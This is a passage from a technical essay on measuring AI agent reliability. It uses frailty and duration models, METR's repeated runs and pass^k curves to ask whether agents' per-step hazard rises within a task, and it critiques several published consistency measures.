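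Another distribution of success rates has the same pass^2 and fits GPT-5's results better. If the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and has an even chance on the rest, all eight runs succeed on 33% of tasks. We can't distinguish this distribution from the beta-binomial one using pairs of runs, but we can using larger groups. Zhao notes that we can estimate every value from pass^1 to pass^n if we have enough tasks and run each one at least $n$ times. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) studies the same setting, in which the number of tasks grows but the number of runs per task stays fixed. In that setting, forecasts for longer series of runs depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

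### Nguyen and Fithian's model of METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian combine these ideas in a model of 26 agents and METR's 228 tasks. They assume that task $i$ has a hidden difficulty

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_F + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that can rise or stay level but never fall. Moss's reanalysis used a straight line here. The family effect $\xi_F$ replaces METR's practice of giving large families less weight. The spreads of the family and task effects can both change with task length, so long tasks may vary more in difficulty than short ones, or less.

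An agent's ability and a task's difficulty give a predicted chance of success, $\tilde p_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_j - \beta\theta_i)$, with the same slope $\beta$ for every agent. The agent's actual chance on the task is drawn from a beta distribution centred on this prediction, and a parameter $\rho$, shared by all agents, controls how far it varies. Nguyen and Fithian call this extra variation overdispersion. It makes repeated runs on a task agree more than ability and difficulty alone would predict.

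The overdispersion parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of a task after accounting for the task's difficulty, so it mainly reflects effects specific to the pairing of agent and task. The intraclass correlation computed from pairs of runs also includes differences in difficulty. Suppose an agent's predicted chance of success is 80% on half the tasks of a given length and 20% on the other half, and $\rho$ is 0.3. Differences in difficulty alone would give an intraclass correlation of 0.36, and the agent-task effects raise it to 0.55.

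A positive $\rho$ also makes repeated runs of a task less informative about the agent's general ability, so the fit gives them less weight. If $\rho$ were 0.5, eight runs of one task would provide only as much information about ability as 1.8 independent runs.

Nguyen and Fithian introduced this parameter partly to account for the high share of unanimous results described in the first section (83%, against a predicted 60%). The excess could come from the task's difficulty for all agents or from the particular pairing of agent and task. The paper gives no value for $\rho$, so readers can't tell from it how much each contributes.

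The cross-validation doesn't settle this either. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each from a fit to the other four. They evaluated the predictions with four scores, each weighted in three ways: by task, by family and by a compromise between the two. Their full model beat the baseline on all 12 combinations, but so did the simpler shared-curve model, which has no family, task or pair effects. All 12 scores depend only on the predicted success rates, so they support the curved relationship between time and difficulty but don't test how the model divides up the remaining variation.

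Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era agents, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes lie in the region where the curve is nearly flat (2 to 30 minutes). Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

Because of the flat region, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's published horizons may therefore measure ability better than they measure time. After rescaling, the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's model match the published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

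### How a bend in difficulty can pass for a changing hazard

An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, regardless of earlier results, might need 20 steps for a two-minute task, 22 for a 30-minute task and 69 for a two-hour task. Perhaps the 30-minute tasks involve a long document that a person reads slowly and the agent reads in one step. The agent would then complete 82% of the two-minute tasks, 80% of the 30-minute tasks and 50% of the two-hour tasks.

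The agent's hazard per step is constant, but someone who treated human time as the agent's progress through a task would calculate a hazard of 10% per minute for the first two minutes, 0.07% per minute until minute 30, and 0.5% per minute after that. They could easily misread this pattern as the agent struggling to set up, settling into routine work and finally losing track.

In this example, tasks of the same length are equally hard, so the intraclass correlation at each length is zero. Repeated runs measure how much tasks of the same length differ, but not how many steps the agent needs per minute of human time, so even a perfect split of the variation between tasks and runs would not remove the error.

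Fitting a shared curve doesn't remove the ambiguity. Nguyen and Fithian's shared spline predicted better than the baseline, whereas METR's earlier attempt with a separate spline for each agent did not. This suggests that the bend comes from the tasks and not from individual agents. But the fit can't rule out that the same parts of long tasks are risky for all agents, although this seems unlikely for the flat region, as explained earlier.

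### Other measures of agreement between runs

Several research groups now publish consistency scores for agents. These scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders because some measure agreement between runs directly, while others compare that agreement with the differences between tasks.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation. They ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search succeeded 6.6% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable.

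The reported variance figures imply that two runs of the same question disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-4o's runs usually agree because it almost always fails. Its intraclass correlation is low because its chance of success also differs little between questions. A higher correlation means that a larger share of the variation lies between tasks, so it can rise even as individual results become less predictable.

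Their estimates also fall as the number of runs grows. GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest questions drops from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues explain that using only a few runs overstates the differences between questions. This is the bias that Milletarì and Kundu describe, which arises because the formula uses the variance of the observed pass rates without subtracting the part due to luck. Based on the 64-run figures, the bias would produce estimates of about 0.48 with two runs and 0.35 with eight, close to the published values. Counting pairs would avoid most of this bias.

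Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure *outcome consistency* instead:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(2\hat p_i-1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_i$ is the observed pass rate on task $i$. A task scores 1 if its runs all agree and 0 if they split evenly. On GAIA's hardest questions, this measure would give GPT-4o about 0.83 and GPT-5 about 0.63, the reverse of their order by intraclass correlation.

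The paper's preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the formula divided the sample variance of a task's runs by the largest variance possible at that pass rate. Unless the runs are unanimous, the sample variance of $K$ pass/fail results is $K/(K-1)$ times that maximum. The score was one minus this ratio, so it was negative for every task with mixed results and was set to 0. In effect, the formula measured the share of tasks with unanimous results. An agent that succeeded in seven of eight runs on every task scored 0, the same as one that succeeded in four of eight. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.56.

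For the three imaginary agents in the table, the corrected scores are 1, 0.625 and 0. They are close to the intraclass correlations because the average success rate is 50%, where the two measures differ only in how they treat small samples. The corrected score is still too high on average when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true value of 0, but it would score 0.2 on average with five runs per task and 0.125 with eight. Princeton chose this version to describe the observed runs, not to estimate an underlying probability, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

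An agent can score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks, as GPT-4o does on GAIA. In the tracker's current results for 15 agents, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80, while another that succeeds 66.5% of the time scores 0.69.

A third measure is the gap between pass^r, the chance that all $r$ runs succeed, and $\mu^r$, where $\mu$ is the single-run success rate. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, propose this gap as a quick test for hidden correlation between runs. If the runs share some hidden condition and are otherwise independent, Jensen's inequality implies that pass^r is at least $\mu^r$ and that the chance of at least one success is at most $1-(1-\mu)^r$.

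When $r$ is 2, this gap equals $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the numerator of the intraclass correlation. The three imaginary agents have gaps of 0.25, 0.14 and −0.04. The gap depends heavily on the average success rate. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it is 12.5 percentage points if the agent succeeds half the time but only 2.4 points if it succeeds 95% of the time.

Tran-Truong and Le recommend investigating a large gap before treating repeated runs as independent. This is sensible for runs of one task, where a shared fault might cause the gap. In results averaged over a benchmark, uneven task difficulty would produce a gap even if every run were independent. The hidden condition in their theorem could be either a shared fault or task difficulty, and their tests used only simulated data, where they knew the cause.

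### Why one result per run can't reveal a bad plan

As in the worked example, repeated runs can identify process A, where tasks differ, but none of these methods can use them to distinguish B, where plans differ, from C, where the hazard falls. The run effect $u_{ijr}$ is meant to capture differences such as the plans in B, but we can't estimate its size from a single pass or fail. If the agent tries a task eight times, the number of successes follows the same binomial distribution under B and C, whatever the task's length.

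A logistic random-effects model doesn't get around this, because its variance for single runs is fixed at $\pi^2/3$, which Hardy and colleagues set by convention, rather than estimated from the data. Extra variation between runs therefore shows up as a gentler slope. Suppose that all tasks of one length are equally hard, that the slope is 1 for runs with an average plan, and that plans vary with a standard deviation of two logits. By the approximation used earlier for task difficulty, the success curve averaged over plans has a slope of about 0.65. A model with that slope and no differences between plans would fit almost equally well.

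Runs with bad plans tend to fail early, so an analyst who reads the gentler slope as a hazard will wrongly conclude that the hazard falls more steeply during each run. The same applies to the shift that Zhao measures between the single-run and pass^2 curves, because it describes a task's hazard averaged over whatever plans the agent chooses.

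## Repeated runs: testing whether the hazard changes within a task

Economists who study unemployment have a similar problem. People who have been out of work for a year tend to find jobs more slowly than people who have just lost theirs, a change in the hazard that economists call *duration dependence*. The dependence is true if a long spell of unemployment lowers each person's chances of finding a job, and spurious if the most employable people find jobs first, so that those still unemployed are the less employable ones. The standard model is the frailty model introduced earlier, in which each person has a multiplier on a shared hazard. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that economists can't use this model to tell true dependence from spurious.

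### How economists separated true from spurious dependence

Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that an observed characteristic can help separate true duration dependence from the effect of varying frailty. Suppose trained workers find jobs at twice the rate of untrained workers with the same frailty. If frailty doesn't vary, the ratio stays at 2 however long people have been unemployed. If it does vary, the most employable trained workers find jobs fastest, so those still unemployed are, apart from their training, less employable than the remaining untrained workers, and the ratio shrinks. With exponentially distributed frailties, it falls to 1.33 by the time half of the untrained workers have found jobs. We can therefore use the shrinking ratio to work out how much frailty varies, and any fall in the hazard that this variation doesn't explain must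 be true duration dependence.

This argument depends on an assumption about very high frailties, as Van den Berg (2000) explains in *Duration Models*. Elbers and Ridder assume that the average frailty is finite. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, allow an infinite average, but the analyst then has to specify how quickly very high frailties become rare. Data with one spell per person can't test either assumption. For one family of frailties with an infinite average, people with constant hazards produce a Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below 1, and the ratio between trained and untrained workers never shrinks. With $\kappa = 0.6$, a true ratio of 2 appears as a steady 1.5, just as it would if everyone had the same frailty and each person's hazard fell.

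The same assumption would determine the conclusion drawn from METR's data. Zhao shows that the frailty model can produce a log-logistic curve with a finite average frailty only if $k$ equals the curve's slope $\beta$. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.61, so an analyst who assumed a finite average would conclude that its hazard falls within each task. But a larger $k$ with an infinite average frailty fits the curve equally well.

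Even when the assumption is right, estimates from single spells are often unstable. Van den Berg reports that small changes in the assumed formulas can change the estimates greatly while barely changing the fit. Methods that avoid such formulas need enormous samples. For one estimator of the frailty distribution, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the logarithm of the sample size, so halving the error from a sample of a million people would take about 300 million.

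A second spell for each person removes much of the difficulty. Honoré (1993) proved in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells* that the analyst then doesn't need the assumption about very high frailties, provided that the length of one spell doesn't affect the next. The analyst also doesn't need an observed characteristic such as training. Agents usually satisfy Honoré's condition, because each run starts without any memory of the previous one.

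An example from Van den Berg shows how a second spell helps. Suppose half of all spells last more than 60 days, and the survival curve is a Weibull with $\kappa = 0.5$. Either everyone shares the same falling hazard, or each person has a constant hazard and frailties vary. Both explanations give the same curve for single spells, but the chance that both of a person's spells last more than 60 days is 25% under the shared falling hazard and 37.5% under constant hazards with varying frailties.

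### What a pass or a fail leaves out

An economist with two spells per person has two durations, which usually differ. In the unemployment example, the chance that one spell lasts more than 30 days and the other more than 90 is again 37.5% with constant hazards, because only the total time matters, but it is 26% with the shared falling hazard. Evaluators of agents can't make this comparison, because a run shows only whether the agent reached the end of the task, and the end is in the same place for every run. METR's data can therefore be used to estimate the chance that two runs both survive 60 minutes of a task, but not the chance that one survives 30 minutes and the other 90.

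As a result, repeated runs don't determine everything that full spells would. The *cumulative hazard* $H_0(t)$ is the total risk from the start of a task to length $t$, for a task with a frailty of 1. According to Zhao, the single-run and pass^2 curves show how much longer a task must be for its cumulative hazard to double, but they don't fully determine the path between doublings unless the average frailty is finite. Three runs of each task remove this ambiguity by also showing where the cumulative hazard triples. Even without a third run, the ambiguity in the cases Zhao works out is about one part in ten million, which is too small to matter.

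A more important limitation is that pass/fail data provide little basis for testing the frailty model itself. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) tested the model using two full spells per individual, with data on jobs and on price changes, and rejected it.

### Two runs as one longer run

In the frailty model with a Weibull hazard, the agent completes task $i$, of length $t$, with probability $p_i = e^{-Z_i(t/s)^k}$. If runs are independent given the task, two runs both succeed with probability

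$$p_i^2 = e^{-2Z_i(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z_i\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}.$$

The last expression is the chance that a single run completes a task with the same frailty that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the spread of frailties is the same at every length, averaging over tasks gives

$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big).$$

The pass^2 curve is therefore the single-run curve shifted towards shorter tasks by $1/k$ doublings of length. This shift doesn't depend on the distribution of frailty. Similarly, the chance that $r$ runs all succeed is $S(r^{1/k}t)$.

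With a constant hazard, $k$ is 1 and the shift is one doubling, because two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a two-hour task. With $k = 2$, a two-hour task carries four times the risk of a one-hour task. Two runs of the one-hour task then carry the same risk as one run of a 1.41-hour task, so the shift is half a doubling.

The table shows the formula's results for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8. Tasks whose hazards fall, stay constant or rise can all produce this single-run curve (see the first section).

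| | Falling hazard, k = 0.8 | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Rising hazard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of a two-hour task succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs of a two-hour task both succeed | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| Shift, in doublings of length | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length at which two runs both succeed half the time | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 85 minutes |

Agreement between runs is evidence of a rising hazard. As explained earlier, for a given single-run curve, a larger $k$ requires tasks of the same length to differ more, so repeated runs agree more often. In the extreme case, the agent always or never completes each task, so the two curves coincide and the shift is zero.

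### The shift in the worked example

In process A of the earlier worked example, where half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the probability that two runs of a 10-step task both succeed equals the probability that one run of a 20-step task succeeds. The shift is exactly one doubling, so the test correctly indicates a constant hazard within each task. A Weibull curve fitted to single runs would have suggested a falling hazard.

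Under process C, the tasks are alike and the hazard falls. Two runs both succeed on 39.3% of 10-step tasks. The single-run curve reaches that level at about 29.8 steps, so the shift is $\log_2 2.98$, or about 1.6 doublings. The shift is above 1, as expected for a falling hazard.

Process B, in which plans differ from run to run, also has a shift of about 1.6, because the test measures a task's hazard averaged over plans.

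A rising hazard gives a shift below 1. Suppose all tasks are alike and the hazard is 1% per step for the first ten steps and 5% after that. Two runs of a 10-step task both succeed 82% of the time. A single run has the same success rate on a task of about 12 steps, so the shift is about 0.26.

### The direction of the hazard without a Weibull formula

The hazard in process C falls but is not Weibull. Its shift is 1.03 doublings for one-step tasks, 1.6 for 10-step tasks and 1.85 for 40-step tasks, whereas a Weibull hazard would give the same shift at every length. Zhao proves that the comparison with 1 still works for non-Weibull hazards.

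We can replace $(t/s)^k$ with any cumulative hazard $H_0(t)$ that keeps rising. Running a task twice doubles its cumulative hazard, so the pass^2 rate at length $t$ equals the single-run rate at the length where $H_0$ is twice $H_0(t)$. We can read that length off the two curves without knowing $H_0$ or the distribution of frailty. If the average hazard up to length $t$, $H_0(t)/t$, never rises with $t$, then doubling a task's length at most doubles its cumulative hazard, so the shift, measured in doublings of length, is at least 1. If the average hazard never falls, the shift is at most 1.

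If the shift is below 1 at some length, then the average hazard since the start must rise at some point, so the hazard can't be constant. It need not rise everywhere, though. The hazard can also rise late in a task even if the shift is above 1 at every length. For example, suppose the hazard is 5% per step for ten steps, 1% for the next ten and 2% for the ten after that. The hazard doubles at step 21, but the average keeps falling.

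### Estimating the shift

METR's data have too few tasks at any one length to compare the two curves point by point. Zhao therefore assumes that the single-run curve is logistic in $x = \log_2 t$, as METR does, and estimates one shift for each agent:

1. For each task, calculate the pass rate and the share of successful pairs of runs, as in the previous section.
2. Fit a logistic curve to the pass rates, which gives an intercept $\hat\alpha$ and a slope $\hat\gamma$. The slope is negative because success falls with length.
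3. Fit a second logistic curve to the shares of successful pairs. Keep the slope at $\hat\gamma$ and let only the intercept move, by an amount $\hat\delta$.
4. Divide $\hat\delta$ by $\hat\gamma$ to get the estimate of $1/k$.
5. Resample the task families 1,000 times, repeat the calculation each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Suppose an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.55 with each doubling of task length, and its pass^2 curve lies 0.28 below its single-run curve on the log-odds scale. The estimated shift is $0.28/0.55$, or about 0.5 doublings, so $k$ is about 2. A gap of 0.55 between the curves would have meant a constant hazard.

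METR's families contain between one and 20 tasks, and in both fits Zhao gives tasks from large families less weight, as METR does.

Although the theorem about the direction of the hazard doesn't need a Weibull formula, the estimates still need a logistic curve. If the logistic assumption is wrong, the curve may fit well at the lengths METR tested but badly at the longer, shifted lengths that the estimator compares the pairs with. For the longest tasks, those shifted lengths lie beyond the data. Zhao gives no general bound on the resulting error. He also tried a version that assumes only that success falls with length, but all of its intervals contained 1 and were too wide to be informative.

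### Results from METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the procedure to METR's two public data releases, Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1. He kept agents with at least two runs on at least 60 tasks, which left 33 in the older release and 20 in the newer. He then looked more closely at the leading agents, those with an estimated 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Five agents in the older release and ten in the newer meet that threshold.

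If all tasks of one length were alike and the hazard fell as steeply as the pooled Weibull curves suggest, with $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the shift would be between 1.1 and 1.7 doublings. The estimates for the leading agents are all lower, from 0.24 to 0.74. The table gives the estimates, with intervals in brackets, for those agents where Zhao could also make an estimate using only pairs of runs from different batches, a safeguard explained below.

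| Release | Agent | 1/k from all pairs | 1/k from different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | o4-mini | 0.39 (0.21 to 0.68) | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) |
| 1.0 | o3 | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.71) | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) |
| 1.0 | GPT-5 | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48) | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) |
| 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.80) | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) |
| 1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.57) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) |
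| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4 | 0.74 (0.51 to 1.07) | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| 1.1 | o3 | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.85) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| 1.1 | GPT-5 | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.76) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| 1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.54 (0.30 to 0.92) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.93) | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

In the older release, the intervals from different batches lie below 1 for all five leading agents. In the newer release, they lie below 1 for three of the five agents with enough data. With all pairs, the intervals lie below 1 for every leading agent in the newer release except Claude Opus 4, or nine of ten.

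GPT-5's results near its horizon allow a rough check by hand. Two runs of a task there both succeed about 5/12 of the time. At the 50% horizon of a log-logistic curve, the predicted pass^2 rate is $1/(1+2^{\beta/k})$, which equals 5/12 when $2^{\beta/k} = 1.4$. Zhao estimates a slope $\beta$ of 1.11 for GPT-5 in the older release, which makes $1/k$ about 0.44, near the top of his interval.

No agent shows clear evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao repeated the analysis with many changes, such as omitting short tasks, weighting all tasks equally or including crashed runs. None of the 626 intervals from all pairs lies wholly above 1, and neither does any of the 43 from runs in different batches or on different days. Because these analyses reuse the same data, repeating them adds little evidence. Some intervals extend above 1, so a falling hazard remains possible for those agents.

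The evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. Without tasks under eight minutes, the intervals still lie below 1 for four of the five leading agents in the older release and nine of the ten in the newer one, so the evidence doesn't depend on very short tasks. But it does depend on how METR obtained the human times. With only the tasks that people completed while being timed, the intervals lie below 1 for three of the five agents in the older release and none of the ten in the newer one.

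Part of the reason may be that this restriction removes most of the longest tasks, where leading agents fail most often, and so leaves less information. But the median $1/k$ across agents in the newer release also changes, from 0.66 with all tasks to 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with tasks whose times are expert estimates. Zhao suggests two possible causes, the mix of tasks and errors in the human times, but he could not establish either. Until someone explains the difference, the newer release is weak evidence for a rising hazard. Zhao didn't separate the older release's different-batch results by the source of the times, so the same weakness may affect them.

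The intervals may also be slightly too narrow. In simulations based on two agents' data, 95% intervals contained the true value between 88% and 95% of the time. This could matter for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose different-batch interval ends at 0.97. Zhao also doesn't adjust for testing several agents. Because the agents attempted the same tasks, a few unusual tasks could shift several estimates in the same direction.

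In the older release, the repeated runs add the most information for o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the slopes for o3 and GPT-5 already suggested a rising hazard.

Another analysis of METR's data gives similar values. In October 2026, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría published a preprint that compares the single-run horizon with the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Zhao reports that the single-run horizon is longer on average by a factor of 2.33 in the older release and 2.39 in the newer one. Merlet Echavarría treated this as a gap in reliability and did not model the hazard, but the frailty model makes the conversion simple. The ratio should equal $4^{1/k}$, so

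$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\ln 2.33}{\ln 4} = 0.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{k} = \frac{\ln 2.39}{\ln 4} = 0.63.$$

A constant hazard would have given a ratio of 4. The result for the newer release is close to Zhao's median of 0.66 over all its agents. The two analyses use somewhat different samples and curves, so their agreement suggests that the figure doesn't depend on the details of the fit. But they use mostly the same runs, so the agreement can't rule out problems in the runs.

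### When runs fail together

The calculation assumes that two runs of a task are independent once we account for the task's difficulty. Besides the infrastructure faults mentioned earlier, runs may share a prompt template or cache state, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* points out. Any extra agreement this causes between runs raises the pass^2 curve towards the single-run curve and makes the shift too small, so a constant or falling hazard can appear to rise.

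Process C shows how large the error can be. Its hazard falls, and independent runs give a shift of about 1.6 on 10-step tasks. If shared faults created a correlation of 0.33 between runs of the same task without changing the single-run success rate, the shift would drop to 1, the same as in process A. With a correlation of 0.5, it would drop to 0.74, and an analyst would conclude that the hazard rises.

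In an example that Zhao calculates, a correlation of only 0.1 lowers the estimate of $1/k$ from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37. Conditions that change steadily over a series of runs can have the opposite effect. If early runs have a better chance of success than later ones, pairs of runs agree less often than expected from their average success rate, and the estimated shift is too large.

Zhao corrects for this by counting only pairs of runs from different batches. He groups each agent's runs by start time, beginning a new batch after a gap of more than an hour. A fault that affects only one batch then can't make both runs in a pair fail. The resulting pass^2 rate is correct only if the agent has the same average chance of success in every batch and METR didn't choose which tasks to rerun based on their results. The method also can't remove the effect of a fault that lasts for several batches,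 such as a broken software package that stays in the test environment for weeks.

On tasks with both same-batch and different-batch pairs of runs, Zhao also tested whether runs from the same batch agree more often. He estimated the excess correlation within batches by comparing how often both runs succeed in each kind of pair. Across all agents, it was −0.04 in the newer release (interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 in the older one (interval −0.11 to 0.12).

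For the leading agents in the newer release, the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.07. Moving any of these agents' estimates up to 1 would take a correlation of at least 0.26, so excess correlation within batches is unlikely to explain the result there. In the older release, the interval for the leading agents runs from −0.43 to 0.82, and a correlation of 0.57 would move one of the estimates to 1. The test therefore can't rule out that within-batch correlation produced the all-pairs results, so Zhao relies on the different-batch estimates for that release.

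The test would usually miss a smaller excess correlation. When Zhao simulated data with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it in only 5 to 13% of simulations, which is little better than reporting a correlation at random 5% of the time.

### What a shape above 1 could mean

If runs are independent and the true value of $k$ is above 1, we can conclude that the agent becomes less reliable during a run only if the prefix assumption holds. If it doesn't, a task's difficulty for the agent may instead grow faster than its human time.

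With $k = 2$, an agent that completes a one-hour task 80% of the time completes a two-hour task of the same frailty with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%, because the longer task has four times the cumulative hazard. If the hazard rises within the task, a quarter of that total falls in the first hour and three quarters in the second. If longer tasks are instead harder throughout, the total is split evenly between the two hours.

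The two cases call for different remedies. Suppose we could give the second half of the two-hour task to a fresh run without losing any necessary information. If the agent had been deteriorating, each half would succeed 80% of the time, which would raise the success rate for the whole task to 64%. If the task is hard throughout, each half would succeed 64% of the time, and the rate for the whole task would stay at 41%.

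Nguyen and Fithian found a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, which shows that difficulty doesn't always grow with human time. This is some reason to take the explanation based on difficulty seriously. But their curve compares different tasks, so it can't show whether risk rises during a run. METR's data are consistent with both explanations.

A shift below 1 can also arise when neither explanation is true. The frailty model gives each task one multiplier that applies throughout, but real tasks may be mostly routine, with a few hard steps in places that vary from task to task. Suppose tasks have one hard step per hour on average, placed at random but fixed across attempts at the same task. The agent gets past each hard step with probability 0.4, however late it comes, and never fails elsewhere.

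A single run of a task lasting $t$ hours then succeeds with probability $e^{-0.6t}$, averaged over tasks. Two runs both get past a given hard step with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so they both complete the task with probability $e^{-0.84t}$. This equals $S(1.4t)$, a shift of $\log_2 1.4$, or 0.49 doublings. The estimator would give a $k$ of about 2, even though hard steps are no more common late in a task and the agent is no worse at them then.

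More generally, if the agent gets past each hard step with probability $q$, the shift is $\log_2(1+q)$, which is always below 1. It approaches 1 only when the risk is spread thinly over many steps that the agent almost always gets right. If hard steps are more frequent in some tasks than in others, the single-run curve becomes gentler but the shift stays the same. Hard steps can therefore produce both a curve like METR's and shifts like those in the table. The different-batch estimates, from 0.24 to 0.67, would correspond to $q$ between about 0.2 and 0.6. Zhao's theorem about other hazard shapes doesn't rule out this explanation, because the theorem also assumes a single multiplier for each task.

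Three runs per task offer a partial check. With $q = 0.4$, the pass^3 curve shifts by $\log_2(1 + 0.4 + 0.16)$, or 0.64 doublings, whereas the frailty model with the same pass^2 shift predicts 0.77. Zhao compared his estimates from two and three runs and found a significant difference for only one of the ten leading agents in the newer release and none of the five in the older one. This is mildly reassuring for the frailty model, but data this noisy could easily hide a gap as small as the one in this example. A record of where each run failed would be more informative, because such hard steps would stop many runs of the same task at the same few places.

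## Experiments on steps: varying length, injecting errors and forking runs

Scoring every step in a run's log shows where the run first went wrong, which METR's tables don't. It can also identify hard steps like those just described. If failures instead become more common late in a run, whatever the step, the hazard probably rises. Logs also record what the agent does after a mistake, which is useful evidence but easy to misread.

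### Accuracy by position is not a hazard

A common way to summarise a step log is to plot the share of steps that succeed at each position in the run. A downward slope does not by itself show that the hazard rises, because the hazard is the chance of failing at a step given no failure so far, and the plotted average includes steps that agents took after an error.

Suppose again that an agent has a 5.5% chance of failing each step until its first error and a 50% chance afterwards. It gets 94.5% of first steps right. By the time step 10 begins, 40% of runs contain an error, so only 77% of tenth steps succeed, even though the hazard (the chance of failing a step when no earlier step has failed) is still 5.5%.

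The average can also stay flat while the hazard changes. In process B of the worked example, each run draws a good or bad plan, and an agent that carries on after mistakes gets 94.5% of steps right at every position. The hazard still falls from 5.5% at step 1 to 2.3% at step 20. In process C, where the hazard falls in every run, 97.7% of twentieth steps succeed if the steps are independent. Plotting both the average and the hazard can therefore help distinguish B from C, as long as scoring continues after the first error.

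In real data the two measures can differ greatly. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record the model had to write several things, including a running count of the records. In one version, Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. The hazard for the count was then 0.7% per step, but 63% of all lines contained a wrong count, because the count rarely became correct again after an error.

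### An accuracy that falls from 0.58 to 0.44

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine language models on four families of artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links with tool calls. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises during a run.

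The paper describes this figure as a pooled average and doesn't mention excluding runs with an earlier error. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recover from a mistake. Under those conditions, average accuracy has to fall as errors accumulate, even if the hazard is constant.

The figures may even support the opposite conclusion. If agents never repaired an error, accuracy at each position would equal the share of runs still free of error. That share starts at 1 and averages 0.58 in the first third, so many runs must fail very early. Its average in the last third is only about a quarter lower. With a single constant hazard, a 32-step run that averaged 0.58 in the first third would average about 0.06 in the last. The pooled hazard therefore seems to fall, probably because Mittal pooled weak models that fail immediately with strong ones that seldom fail. We can't tell from either reading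 what happens within a run. Mittal has released the raw runs, so anyone could calculate the hazard directly by dividing the number of first errors at each step by the number of runs with no earlier error, separately for each model and task family.

Two other results in the paper fit poorly with a rising hazard. A constant hazard described success better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task family. Mittal also uses an average reliability of 0.61 per step to project 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The projections look more like averages over models and tasks of very different reliability, which would fall slowly as tasks get longer because of Jensen's inequality.

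First errors can cluster early in failed runs even if the early steps are no more dangerous than later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, and it placed the original fault, at the median, 18% of the way through. With a constant hazard of 10% per step, the median first error in failed 33-step runs would come about a fifth of the way through, because few runs get far enough to make their first error late.

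### One task at several lengths

Zhao's repeated-run results left open whether agents become less reliable during a task or longer tasks are harder throughout. Checking runs partway through a task could distinguish the two. In the earlier example with $k = 2$, 80% of the runs of the two-hour task should still be on track after an hour if the hazard rises during the task, but only 64% if the task is harder throughout. Zhao recommends this kind of experiment, using repeated runs of nested prefixes of one task.

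Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that can run to any length. The language model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. The words come in random order and the model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so tasks differ little in difficulty.

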